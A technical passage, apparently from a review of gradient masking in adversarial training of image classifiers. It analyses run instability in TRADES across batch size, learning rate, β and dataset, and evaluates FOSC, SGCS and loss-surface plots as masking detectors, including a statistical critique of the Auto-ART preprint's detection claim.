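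The interval excludes any rate at which the observed count, or a more extreme one, would have less than a 2.5% chance of occurring. For zero unstable runs out of $n$, the upper limit is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n=0.025$, which is 31% for ten runs and 71% for three.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if two settings had the same underlying rate. This probability is 0.003 for batch sizes of 256 and 512, so the difference remains significant after correcting for three comparisons. It is 0.21 for batch sizes of 128 and 256. The data therefore show that a batch size of 512 is safer than 256, but they do not establish that 128 is worse than 256.

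Ten stable runs do not show that a setting is safe. If the true rate of instability at a batch size of 512 were 31%, a researcher who trained five models would have an 84% chance of getting at least one that was unstable. Bringing the upper limit on that rate below 10% would require 36 stable runs in a row.

Counting also throws information away, because a run with a difference of 7.9 points and one with 0.2 both count as stable.

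### A decaying learning rate

Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in their main sweeps, which is unusual, but lowered it during training in a separate experiment. In that experiment, all three runs with β = 1 were unstable, with a PGD-10 accuracy of 28.8% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 4.8%. This 24-point gap is larger than the 18.3-point gap in the unstable run examined earlier. None of the three runs with β = 3 was unstable.

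A decaying learning rate does not prevent masking when β is low. Whether it helps at β = 3 is less certain. All three runs with a decaying rate were stable there, while seven of the ten runs with a constant rate and a batch size of 256 were unstable. This comparison assumes that the other settings match. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07 for the difference, and five stable runs out of five would have given p = 0.03.

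The comparison between β = 1 and β = 3 in this experiment has the same problem. With three runs per group, there are 20 ways to pick which three of the six runs fail, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the test cannot give a p-value below 0.1. The evidence for the β effect is stronger than this test alone can show, because the effect also appears in the main sweeps and an AutoAttack accuracy of 4.8% is far below the usual 20%.

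A decaying learning rate could also lower the count without preventing masking. PGD accuracy usually jumps just after the first cut in the rate, as Rice and colleagues found for PGD-AT. An unmasked checkpoint saved after the cut may then score higher than a masked one saved before it, so the selection rule would keep the unmasked one. Running Square on checkpoints from before the cut would show whether any of them are masked.

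### Do batch size and learning rate act through their ratio?

Smaller batches and larger learning rates both make training noisier. The gradient from a batch of $B$ images differs from the gradient over the whole training set by a random error with a variance of $\sigma^2/B$. An update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate $\eta$, so it adds a variance of $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ to the weights. Moving the weights a given distance down a steady slope takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\eta$, and the noise accumulated on the way is therefore proportional to

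$$\frac1\eta\cdot\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{B}.$$

*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) derives this dependence on $\eta/B$ by treating training as a continuous random process and finds that networks trained with the same ratio behave approximately the same way.

In the batch-size sweep, the ratio of learning rate to batch size is 7.8, 3.9 and 2.0 (in units of $10^{-4}$) for batches of 128, 256 and 512. In the learning-rate sweep, with batches of 256, it is 0.4, 2.0 and 3.9 for rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At β = 3, the number of unstable runs follows this ratio across both sweeps. This is an interpretation of Li and colleagues' tables, not an argument they make. Only one pair of settings tests it directly, because a rate of 0.05 with a batch of 256 has the same ratio as a rate of 0.1 with a batch of 512. Even if both settings had zero unstable runs out of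 ten, their true rates of instability could differ by up to 31 percentage points.

Experiments with PGD-AT provide some independent evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 64 to 512, either keeping the learning rate the same or scaling it to keep the ratio fixed. For WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer residual network, PGD-10 accuracy varied by 6.4 points across batch sizes at the same learning rate and by 1.7 points at the same ratio. For ResNet-18, it varied by 2.9 and 1.1 points. The ratio therefore matters beyond TRADES, but these experiments did not measure AutoAttack accuracy, so they cannot show whether it affects masking.

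Lowering the ratio of learning rate to batch size reduces noise, but it also shortens training in one sense. Li and colleagues train for a fixed number of epochs, so doubling the batch size halves the number of updates. With the default settings, the learning rates of all 39,000 updates add up to 3,900. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size reduces this total to 1,950. Masking may need more training to develop than these runs provide. Training with batches of 512 for 400 epochs would separate the two explanations. If noise is the cause, those runs should stay stable.

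Masking could also set in at a rate proportional to $\eta/B$, but this fits poorly with the steep drop from ten unstable runs out of ten at a batch size of 128 to none out of ten at 512. Suppose that masking sets in at random moments, at a rate per epoch proportional to $\eta/B$, and then lasts through the final checkpoint. If 30% of runs stay stable at a batch size of 256, then $0.3^2$, or 9%, should stay stable at 128, and $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 55%, at 512. The probability of ten unstable runs at 128 would then be 39%, but the probability of no unstable runs at 512 would be only 0.2%. The latter would rise to 12% if the true share of stable runs at 256 were 65%, the upper end of what the count allows.

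A steeper relation would not be surprising. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) derives that the chance of training settling in a flat minimum of the loss rather than a sharp one depends exponentially on batch size and learning rate. However, the theory is about ordinary training, and nobody has shown that TRADES models with and without gradient masking correspond to different kinds of minima.

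Three other findings limit the ratio reading.

- Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, explain why the proportional rule fails when the learning rate is large or the batch is small. The settings with the most unstable runs lie in that direction.
- In ordinary training, more noise tends to help. *Three Factors* associates a higher ratio with wider minima and better accuracy on new images. If noise promotes masking in TRADES, it must do so through something specific to the method or the data.
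- Noise cannot explain the effect of β. Raising β from 1 to 6 multiplies the penalty's share of the gradient by six, which at a given learning rate makes the updates larger and noisier. Instability nevertheless becomes rarer.

These settings do not cause masking in PGD-AT, at least on CIFAR-10, so small batches alone are not enough to cause it. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with batch sizes from 8 to 512 and an initial learning rate of 0.05. With a batch size of 8, the initial ratio of learning rate to batch size is 16 times the default of Li and colleagues. For the early-stopped checkpoint of that run, the gap between 20-step PGD with ten restarts and AutoAttack was 2.6 points. The gap was no more than 3.2 points for any batch size.

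### The number of classes

Li and colleagues link instability to the number of classes, but the three datasets differ in other ways as well.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 3,072 | 12,288 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and total number of images, so resolution cannot explain a difference between them. But CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and the network's predictions on it are much less accurate and less confident. Any of these could be the cause. Low confidence is a plausible candidate, because TPGD is most likely to return a harmless perturbation when the prediction is uncertain.

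Tiny ImageNet has as many images per class as CIFAR-100, so comparing the two separates the effect of more classes from the effect of fewer examples per class. But the datasets differ in other ways. Each Tiny ImageNet image has four times as many values for the attacker to change, and each epoch has twice as many updates at the same batch size, so training can't match in both epochs and updates. The size of the training set may also affect how much noise the network tolerates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the batch size that gives the best test accuracy is proportional to the learning rate times the number of training images. By that measure, at the same learning rate, a batch size of 256 on Tiny ImageNet corresponds to 128 on CIFAR-100, a setting in which all ten runs were unstable.

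The eight-point threshold for counting a run as unstable is also harder to reach on CIFAR-10. On a CIFAR-100 run without masking, PGD-10 and Square give almost the same accuracy, so masking has to shift the difference by about 8 points. On CIFAR-10, Square is normally weaker than PGD, by nearly 3 points for the model that Zhang and colleagues released, so a similar model would need a shift of almost 11 points. Some of the CIFAR-10 runs that count as stable could therefore be partly masked.

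Having more classes does not widen the gap for PGD-AT. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points on CIFAR-100 for the same WRN-28-4 network. TRADES does not always fail with many classes either, since the TRADES baselines of Gonçalves and colleagues had ordinary gaps on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

Two experiments that need little compute could test whether the number of classes is the main cause of masking. The first is to train on the same CIFAR-100 images using the dataset's second set of labels, which groups the 100 classes into 20 broader ones. The second is to keep only 500 images per class of CIFAR-10 and train for ten times as many epochs. If masking persists with the 20 broad classes and appears in the reduced CIFAR-10, the number of classes is not the main cause.

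### Settings in common use

Pang and colleagues list the settings of 21 adversarial-training papers on CIFAR-10. Eleven use a batch size of 128, five use 256 and none uses more. Fourteen start from a learning rate of 0.1. Li and colleagues' batch size and initial learning rate are therefore ordinary, and the only batch size that gave them no unstable runs is larger than any on the list. Unlike their main sweeps, however, all 21 papers lower the learning rate during training.

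The original TRADES recipe keeps the learning rate constant for almost all of training. It uses a rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, cuts the rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. Until that cut, its ratio of learning rate to batch size is the same as in the ten CIFAR-100 runs with β = 3, all of which were unstable. Yet the released CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary gap. The different dataset, the larger network, the β of 6 or the single epoch at the lower rate could explain this.

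The usual choice of β on CIFAR-10 is 6. Teymourian and colleagues use it in all their experiments, following Zhang and colleagues' recommendation. Since instability was rarer at higher β, most published CIFAR-10 models probably avoid the worst conditions. The risk is greater for someone who lowers β to gain clean accuracy, or who applies the CIFAR-10 recipe to a harder dataset without checking it.

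### Evidence from other networks

The largest set of comparable results comes from Pang and colleagues, who re-implemented TRADES and trained 34-layer wide residual networks in 17 configurations. They varied the width, the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), the activation function and the treatment of batch normalisation during the attack. The gap between accuracy under PGD-10 with five restarts and accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 2.6 to 3.9 points. A setting can greatly affect robustness while barely changing how much PGD overestimates it. For one network, raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 50.94% to 53.83%, but the gap only fell from 3.7 to 3.6 points.

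Those networks are all much larger than the ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues, and all were trained on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues used a smaller network, the WRN-28-4, and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Averaged over several seeds, the gaps were 2.7 points for β = 3, 2.8 for β = 6 and 3.2 for β = 9. At β = 3, the spread in AutoAttack accuracy between seeds was only 0.3 points, so no run there can have lost half its robustness.

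The closest match in architecture comes from Stutz and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.05, which they cut three times. Their ratio of learning rate to batch size starts at 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, the same as the default of Li and colleagues. They also trained MART, a variant of TRADES that multiplies the KL penalty by one minus the probability of the true class on the clean image, which gives the penalty more weight when the network is less sure of the true class. MART also applies a classification loss to the perturbed images, and finds those images with a label-based attack instead of TPGD. The table gives accuracies for early-stopped checkpoints on 1,000 test images, under 20-step PGD with ten restarts and under AutoAttack.

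| β | TRADES, PGD | TRADES, AutoAttack | Gap | MART, PGD | MART, AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4% | 40.4% | 3.0 | 49.7% | 44.6% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 47.7% | 45.1% | 2.6 | 46.7% | 42.6% | 4.1 |
| 6 | 49.9% | 46.6% | 3.3 | 50.8% | 45.3% | 5.5 |
| 9 | 50.3% | 47.0% | 3.3 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 |

Restarts can help PGD escape from masked regions, which would narrow the gap, but the AutoAttack accuracies are ordinary for a ResNet-18. Even the TRADES model with β = 1 shows no sign of masking, whereas all three of Li and colleagues' runs with β = 1 and a decaying learning rate failed. Judging by their accuracies, those runs appear to have used CIFAR-100. If so, the dataset is a likely reason for the difference. However, the comparison has only one run per value of β, and four stable runs out of four are compatible with an instability rate of up to 60%.

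MART's gap is about two points larger than TRADES's at every β except 3, where it is 1.5 points larger. Because MART uses a label-based training attack, this extra gap cannot come from TPGD. Without separate figures for Square, it is unclear whether masking contributes to it.

Other variants that researchers checked more directly show little sign of gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) introduces ARoW, which applies a stronger penalty to less robust images, and tests it on a WRN-34-10 with each of the four attacks in AutoAttack. ARoW's accuracy stayed stable across the attacks, whereas GAIRAT's dropped sharply under APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that AutoAttack is about as strong as a purely gradient-based attack against its two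 defences, ACAT and DAJAT. Both papers evaluate their own methods, and they test finished models rather than many seeds, so their results do not rule out occasional failures.

### Weaker training attacks

Stopping the training attack soon after it fools the network improves clean accuracy but also widens the gap, including in PGD-AT. In Pang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early stopping lowered PGD-10 accuracy by less than a point but AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 points. The gap grew from 5.1 points to between 6.1 and 7.2. Stutz and colleagues tested a similar method that continues the attack for three more steps after the first error. Their early-stopped model had a gap of 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 for their ordinary PGD-AT baseline.

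It is unclear whether these models mask gradients, because neither paper reports separate Square Attack results for them. But PGD overestimates their robustness, as it can with TRADES, whose training attack can also return perturbations that do little harm. A trainer who weakens the attack to gain clean accuracy should therefore expect PGD to measure only part of the resulting loss of robustness.

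## First-order stationarity as a test for masking

Running Square Attack on one checkpoint takes about as much compute as an epoch of training, so it is impractical after every epoch. Li and colleagues look for a warning sign that takes less compute, using the PGD-10 attack that validation already runs. If a model's gradients point the attack in poor directions, it may finish its ten steps without getting near a maximum of the loss. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could rise, based on the gradient at the point where the attack stops.

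### Definition and closed form

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced FOSC to measure how well the attack inside PGD-AT solves its maximisation problem. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation at which the attack stops and $g=\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss there. Then

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle \delta'-\delta,\;g\rangle,$$

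where $\langle a,b\rangle=\sum_i a_ib_i$. If the loss were exactly linear with slopes $g$, moving from $\delta$ to $\delta'$ would change it by $\langle\delta'-\delta,g\rangle$, so FOSC is the largest further rise that the budget would allow. It is never negative, because the attack can always stay where it is. The idea comes from the Frank–Wolfe gap, a measure of convergence in constrained optimisation.

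Finding this maximum takes no search. The term $\langle\delta,g\rangle$ does not depend on $\delta'$, and $\langle\delta',g\rangle$ is a sum with one term per pixel value. Each term $\delta'_ig_i$ is largest at $\delta'_i=\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, where it equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$. Therefore

$$c(\delta)=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle=\sum_i|g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon-\delta_i\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\big),$$

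where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The bracket on the right is the distance that a pixel value can still move uphill, from 0 up to $2\varepsilon$. FOSC multiplies each distance by the steepness of the slope and adds up the results.

Take an image with two pixels, a budget of 1 and a gradient of (3, −1), so that $\|g\|_1=4$.

| Perturbation | Inner product with the gradient | FOSC |
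|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −4 | 8 |

At (1, −1), both pixels have already moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss. At (1, 1), the second pixel could still move down by 2 along a slope of 1. At (−1, 1), both pixels are at the wrong end of their allowed range, and FOSC has its maximum of $2\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The gradient norm is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, at all three points, so it can't be used to distinguish a finished attack from one that has gone the wrong way. Wang and colleagues reject it as a criterion for constrained problems like this one.

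FOSC is zero when every pixel value either has a slope of zero or is already at the end of the interval that its slope points to. This guarantees that the attack has found the worst perturbation only if the loss is concave within the budget, meaning that it curves downward like a dome. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

$$\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\delta')-L(\delta)\;\le\;c(\delta).$$

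Wang and colleagues assume a strong form of concavity in their proof that training converges, and a model with masked gradients can violate this assumption badly. In the earlier one-dimensional example, PGD with steps of 2 ends at $\delta=0$, where the slope is 0.02 and the FOSC is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. But the loss can still rise by 1.72, from 0.28 to 2.0, because the high peak lies beyond a dip.

### FOSC in ordinary adversarial training

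Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and sorted the adversarial test images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and the loss rose almost linearly as FOSC approached zero. They also followed 20 images through the steps of the attack. FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. FOSC is therefore the better guide to convergence, because the same loss can be the maximum an attack could reach on one image and well below the maximum on another.

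They then used FOSC to control training. The attack on each training image stops once its FOSC drops below a limit. This limit starts at 0.5 and declines to zero over the epochs, so the network trains on weak attacks first and strong ones later. On a wide residual network, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.70%. Under the C&W attack, which uses a different loss, accuracy only rose from 46.8% to 47.27%. Some of the PGD gain may therefore reflect overestimated robustness. AutoAttack could have settled whether it does, but the study predates it.

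These experiments indicate what FOSC values to expect from a PGD-AT network, although none of them tested FOSC as a detector of gradient masking. FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so some rise during training is normal. Late in training, less than 30% of FOSC values lay between 0 and 0.1, so ten PGD steps are often too few to converge. Accuracy on the test images is consistent with this, as it fell from 44.39% under PGD-10 to 40.02% under 20-step PGD.

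### The jump in an unstable TRADES run

Li and colleagues plot FOSC over the course of training and find that it jumps in an unstable run while PGD-10 accuracy hardly moves. (They multiply FOSC by ten in the plot, so anyone reading values off it has to divide them by ten.)

The jump suggests that the loss surface has become more irregular at the scale of the attack's steps. If the loss were linear, ten steps of 2/255 would bring every pixel value to the correct end of its interval, and FOSC would be zero. A FOSC above zero after such an attack therefore means that some slopes changed sign during it, or that some pixels reached pure black or white, a complication discussed below. In the one-dimensional example, the slope changes sign at every step because the attack keeps crossing the crest. A related measure, SGCS, directly compares the gradient signs at different steps.

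PGD-10 accuracy gives no such warning because two effects offset each other. The model becomes less robust, which should lower its accuracy, but the attack also becomes worse at finding adversarial examples, which raises it. FOSC depends only on where the attack stopped and the loss gradient there, so it can reveal the second effect separately from the first.

FOSC also takes very little compute. PGD-10 computes ten gradients per image, and FOSC needs one more, at the final point. The closed form then takes only a multiplication and a sum. For 1,000 validation images over 200 epochs, this adds 200,000 gradient computations, less than half of what a single training epoch needs. An evaluator can avoid even these by using the gradient from the tenth step, which is computed at the point just before the last move.

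However, a high FOSC does not prove masking, because an attack with too few steps also produces one. Suppose the loss rises by 0.1 per level and the attack, with a budget of 8, stops at $\delta=5$, before it causes an error. FOSC is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, almost twice the value in the masked example, yet a few more steps would make the model misclassify the image. Running the attack for longer distinguishes the two cases. If FOSC falls towards zero and accuracy drops to its value under Square, the attack had stopped too early.

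In the unstable run examined earlier, APGD-CE broke many images that PGD-10 had missed, so PGD-10 had converged badly. Square lowered accuracy further, and measuring FOSC at the end of APGD-CE would help explain this second drop. A high value would mean that APGD-CE fails to converge on this loss surface even with 100 steps and a shrinking step size. A value near zero would mean that it converges to local maxima where the loss is too low.

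### Masked models with a low FOSC

FOSC cannot distinguish a low maximum from a high one. In the one-dimensional example, the crest at $\delta=1$ is a sharp corner, so the slope never vanishes there. If the crest were rounded, PGD with very short steps would settle at its top, where the slope and FOSC are both zero, and still miss the higher peak. So a better-tuned attack can lower FOSC on a masked model without finding any more adversarial examples.

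Vanishing gradients cause a different failure, in which FOSC is low even though the attack has not converged. FOSC is proportional to the gradient, so dividing every slope by 1,000 also divides FOSC by 1,000. In the two-pixel example, this would reduce the FOSC of the worst possible perturbation from 8 to 0.008, making it look almost converged. Overconfident models shrink gradients by about this much. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the logits by ten makes the cross-entropy gradient roughly 700 times smaller, because the probability of the wrong classes shrinks far more than the slopes of the logits grow. If the gradient rounds to zero and the attack stalls, FOSC is exactly zero.

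The slope can even be zero at a minimum. TPGD's objective has a minimum at the clean image, so FOSC is zero there before the attack takes its first step. A FOSC value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack and loss were used.

An attack can also converge on an unsuitable loss, so a FOSC near zero for cross-entropy would not rule out an overestimate of robustness like the one for sensible adversarial training.

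### Comparing values between models

The size of FOSC depends on several things unrelated to convergence, including the number of pixel values, because the closed form sums over all of them. With an average absolute slope of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, FOSC can range from 0 to 1.9 on a CIFAR image. On a Tiny ImageNet image, which has four times as many values, it can reach 7.7. The units of the pixel values don't matter, as long as the budget and the gradient use the same ones.

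Confidence also matters because the cross-entropy gradient is small when the true class has a high probability and large when it has a low one. Images that the attack has already broken therefore tend to have large gradients, which can dominate an average over the whole validation set. In the unstable run of Li and colleagues, 71% of the images were either misclassified from the start or broken by PGD-10. Whether the attack could have raised their loss further is irrelevant to masking. An average over the surviving images is more informative, and the full distribution of their values is better still because masking may affect only some of them.

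Dividing FOSC by its largest possible value removes the effects of gradient size and pixel count:

$$\rho=\frac{c(\delta)}{2\varepsilon\|g\|_1}=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\langle\delta,g\rangle}{\varepsilon\|g\|_1}\right).$$

The three perturbations in the two-pixel example have $\rho$ values of 0, 0.25 and 1. Shrinking the gradient a thousandfold doesn't change these values, so $\rho$ can detect an attack that has stalled because the gradient is small. But $\rho$ is undefined when the gradient is zero, and it can be large next to a smooth maximum inside the budget, where the gradient is tiny but not aligned with the perturbation. An evaluator should therefore look at both $\rho$ and the size of the gradient.

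Two implementation details can also distort FOSC. By default, PyTorch's cross-entropy function averages the loss over the batch, so in a batch of 256 the gradient for each image is 256 times too small. PGD is unaffected because it uses only the gradient's signs, but FOSC shrinks by the same factor. The closed form also ignores the valid pixel range. A colour value of 250 can rise by only five levels before it reaches 255, but the formula assumes that it can rise by eight. If the loss gradient at that value is positive, the missing three levels keep FOSC above zero however long the attack runs. Using each pixel's actual limits instead of $\pm\varepsilon$ fixes this.

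### Calibrating a threshold against Square Attack

Li and colleagues use a FOSC threshold to decide which checkpoints to save and when to add noise to the training images, but they don't give its value. Wang and colleagues' limit of 0.5 can't be used instead, because it was a starting point for weak training attacks on a different network.

Square Attack can supply the missing reference. A researcher would train several networks with the intended settings and save checkpoints throughout training. For each checkpoint, they would measure FOSC at the end of PGD-10 and the share of images classified correctly under PGD-10 but not under Square, using the same images for both measurements. The threshold is the FOSC value that best separates checkpoints with a large share from those with a small one. This requires many Square runs, but only once for each combination of dataset, architecture and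 training method. Afterwards, the researcher can use FOSC alone during training and run Square on the checkpoint they finally select.

The threshold should be strict, because accepting a masked epoch does much more harm than rejecting an unmasked one. Wrongly rejecting a fifth of the unmasked epochs still leaves plenty to choose from. But if 50 epochs are masked and the threshold catches 95% of them, two or three will remain, and the selection rule will probably pick one of these because masking inflates PGD-10 accuracy.

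The batch-size sweep of Li and colleagues, with 17 unstable runs and 13 stable ones, gives an idea of how much data such a calibration needs. Even if a threshold fixed in advance separated the two groups perfectly, the 95% intervals would still include miss rates of up to 20% on unstable runs and false-alarm rates of up to 25% on stable ones. A threshold chosen on those runs would have to be tested on new runs, not just on other epochs of the old ones, because neighbouring epochs have similar weights and are far from independent.

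A relative threshold might transfer better between settings. For example, the program could reject an epoch when its FOSC exceeds three times the median of the previous 20 epochs. This rule suits sudden jumps like the one in the unstable run and doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It fails if masking sets in gradually, or so early that the run has no epochs without masking for comparison. A cut in the learning rate may also trigger a false alarm.

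Square is an imperfect reference. It can miss partial masking on CIFAR-10, and it can beat PGD-10 only because ten steps were too few, in which case the calibrated threshold will flag weak attacks as well as masking. This hardly matters for choosing a checkpoint, since PGD-10 accuracy is unreliable either way. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks such as Square can be weak against randomised ensembles, for example when the models in them mask gradients. This matters mainly when applying the same calibration to defences other than TRADES.

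### The 92% detection rate in *Auto-ART*

The 2026 preprint *Auto-ART* uses a measure that it calls FOSC to screen models before a full evaluation, and reports that this screening step correctly identifies gradient masking in 92% of cases. The measure is not the one that Wang and colleagues defined. It is the average length of the loss gradient,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\big\|_2,$$

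and the screening step treats values above 0.1 as a sign of masking. The formula contains neither a perturbation nor a budget, so it cannot measure whether an attack has converged. It would give 3.2 for all three perturbations in the two-pixel example. It also changes with the units of the pixel values, and vanishing gradients make a model look safer.

The 92% comes from 12 "known-masking" configurations, of which the full screening step flagged 11. *Auto-ART* does not name these configurations or explain how its author, Abhijit Talluri, determined that they mask gradients. The gradient measure alone flagged 75% of them. The full step also uses a feature-based robustness score and the difference between white-box and black-box accuracy. Without the gradient measure, it flagged 67%.

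Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach at least 92% detection on 12 known-masking configurations. The evaluation apparently used the same 12, so its result of 11 detections shows how well the threshold fits its own calibration data. He also built the framework and ran the evaluation himself. Even without the tuning, 11 out of 12 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 62%. The preprint reports p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of the full step over single signals, but a paired test on 12 configurations cannot give a p-value that low for 11 detections against nine. Repeating the evaluation with five random seeds does not help, because it adds no new configurations.

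The abstract also describes the figure as the share of *flagged* configurations that mask gradients, but the underlying table reports the share of *masked* configurations that the screening step flags. These can differ widely. If a test flagged 11 of 12 masked models and 11 of 100 unmasked ones, it would catch 92% of the masked models, but only half of its warnings would be correct. Talluri reports no false-alarm rate on models known to be unmasked.

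The preprint lists values for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and they suggest that the measure mostly tracks low robustness. It rises almost steadily from 0.04 for a model with 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy to 0.14 for the least robust model, at 43.21%. Only the two least robust models exceed the threshold, and *Auto-ART* cites their lower accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients. Wong and colleagues trained the less robust of the two on random-start FGSM. The PGD accuracy they reported for this method is only about three points above the AutoAttack figure, which is an ordinary gap, so the warning for this model is probably a false alarm.

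## Gradient direction, loss surfaces and other checks

FOSC depends on the gradient at the point where an attack stops, and it shrinks when the gradient shrinks. Step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS) compares the directions of the gradients throughout the attack, regardless of their size. Li and colleagues use both measures and plots of the loss surface. Researchers testing other defences also compare gradients with finite differences or vary the strength of the attack. Each of these checks misses some kinds of masking, and a few can flag a model that has none.

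### Step-wise gradient cosine similarity

A PGD attack with $k$ steps computes a gradient at each of the points $x^0,\dots,x^{k-1}$. Let $s^i=\operatorname{sign}\nabla_xL(f_\theta(x^i),y)$, a list with +1 or −1 for every pixel value. For one image,

$$\mathrm{SGCS}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(s^i,s^j),$$

and the reported figure is the average over all images. Li and colleagues take the measure from Lee, Bae and Yoon's *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

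If two sign vectors differ at $m$ of $d$ pixel values, their inner product is $(d-m)-m$ and each has length $\sqrt d$, so their cosine is $1-2m/d$. A cosine of 1 means all signs match, and 0 means half of them differ, as with two random vectors. At 0.2, 40% differ, which is about 1,230 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image.

SGCS needs no extra gradients, because PGD computes all of them anyway. The program doesn't even have to store them. If $S$ is the sum of the $k$ sign vectors, then

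$$\mathrm{SGCS}=\frac{\|S\|_2^2/d-k}{k(k-1)}.$$

For ten steps, the lowest possible value is −1/9, or about −0.11, which occurs when every pixel value has five positive and five negative signs. PGD reaches this minimum in the earlier one-dimensional example, where it keeps jumping across the crest. A value near zero is therefore close to the minimum and means that many steps cancel each other.

In Li and colleagues' unstable run, SGCS fell sharply in the same epoch in which FOSC jumped. They plot the fall but give no values, so it can't be used to set a threshold for other experiments. They repeated the measurement with a decaying learning rate, comparing an unstable run at β = 1 with a regular one at β = 6. PGD-10 accuracy also fluctuated strongly in that unstable run. But these two runs differ in β as well as in stability, so the comparison between two seeds at the same setting is better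 evidence.

SGCS ignores the size of the slopes, so dividing every slope by 1,000 doesn't change SGCS unless the slopes round to zero. But a pixel value with almost no effect on the loss then counts as much as an important one. Very small slopes change sign easily, so SGCS can be low even if the attack steadily increases the loss by changing the pixel values that matter.

### From FOSC to SGCS

Li and colleagues argue that a positive FOSC implies an SGCS below 1, and they prove this for an input that is a single number. They assume $k\alpha>\varepsilon$, so $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ in one direction would go past the budget. If SGCS were 1, every step would go in the same direction and the attack would end at an edge of the permitted interval. According to their proof, a positive FOSC means the attack ended away from the edges, so SGCS cannot be 1.

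The proof has a gap, because FOSC is also positive at an edge where the slope points back into the interval. Suppose the budget is 8 and the attack takes ten steps of 0.85 from the clean input. The loss rises until $\delta=7.8$ and then falls. Nine steps bring the attack to 7.65, and the projection stops the tenth at 8. The ten gradients that SGCS compares, the last computed at 7.65, are all positive, so SGCS is 1. At 8 the slope is negative, so FOSC has its largest possible value, 16 times the absolute slope.

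The conclusion does hold if the attack can reach the edge one step earlier, which requires $(k-1)\alpha\ge\varepsilon$. If all the signs agree, $x^{k-1}$ is already at the edge and its gradient points outward, so the last step changes nothing and FOSC is zero. The same reasoning applies to each pixel value of an image separately, if the FOSC calculation uses the actual limits of the pixel range. The usual PGD-10 can reach the edge by its ninth step even from a random start, because nine steps of 2/255 cover 18 levels and the permitted interval is 16 levels wide.

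A positive FOSC after PGD-10 thus guarantees that at least one gradient sign changed during the attack. But a change in one of the 3,072 pixel values is enough, so a positive FOSC doesn't tell us how far SGCS falls. Sign changes also don't guarantee a positive FOSC. If every sign at the first step is the opposite of the sign at the other nine, SGCS is 0.6, but the attack can still reach the edges of the allowed perturbation range that match the later signs, where FOSC is zero.

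SGCS and FOSC can also both take their ideal values on a masked model. Suppose the loss rises gently from $\delta=-3$ to $\delta=8$ but has a high peak at $\delta=-6$, where the model makes an error. Starting at 0, PGD moves right to 8 and stays there. SGCS is 1 and FOSC is 0, but PGD has missed the adversarial example at $\delta=-6$.

### Loss-surface plots

A loss-surface plot shows the loss around one image along two directions. Li and colleagues plot

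$$z(a,b)=L\big(f_\theta(x+a\,r_1+b\,r_2),y\big),$$

where $r_1$ is the sign of the gradient at the clean image and each entry of $r_2$ is +1 or −1 at random. The program evaluates the loss on a grid of values for $a$ and $b$ and draws it as a height. A grid of 41 × 41 points takes 1,681 forward passes. The surface is highly rugged for the unstable run but not for the regular one.

The plot is consistent with the jump in FOSC and the fall in SGCS, but a bumpy loss surface alone does not prove masking. The logit-pairing model that Engstrom and colleagues tested also had a bumpy surface, and gradient attacks still broke it with enough steps.

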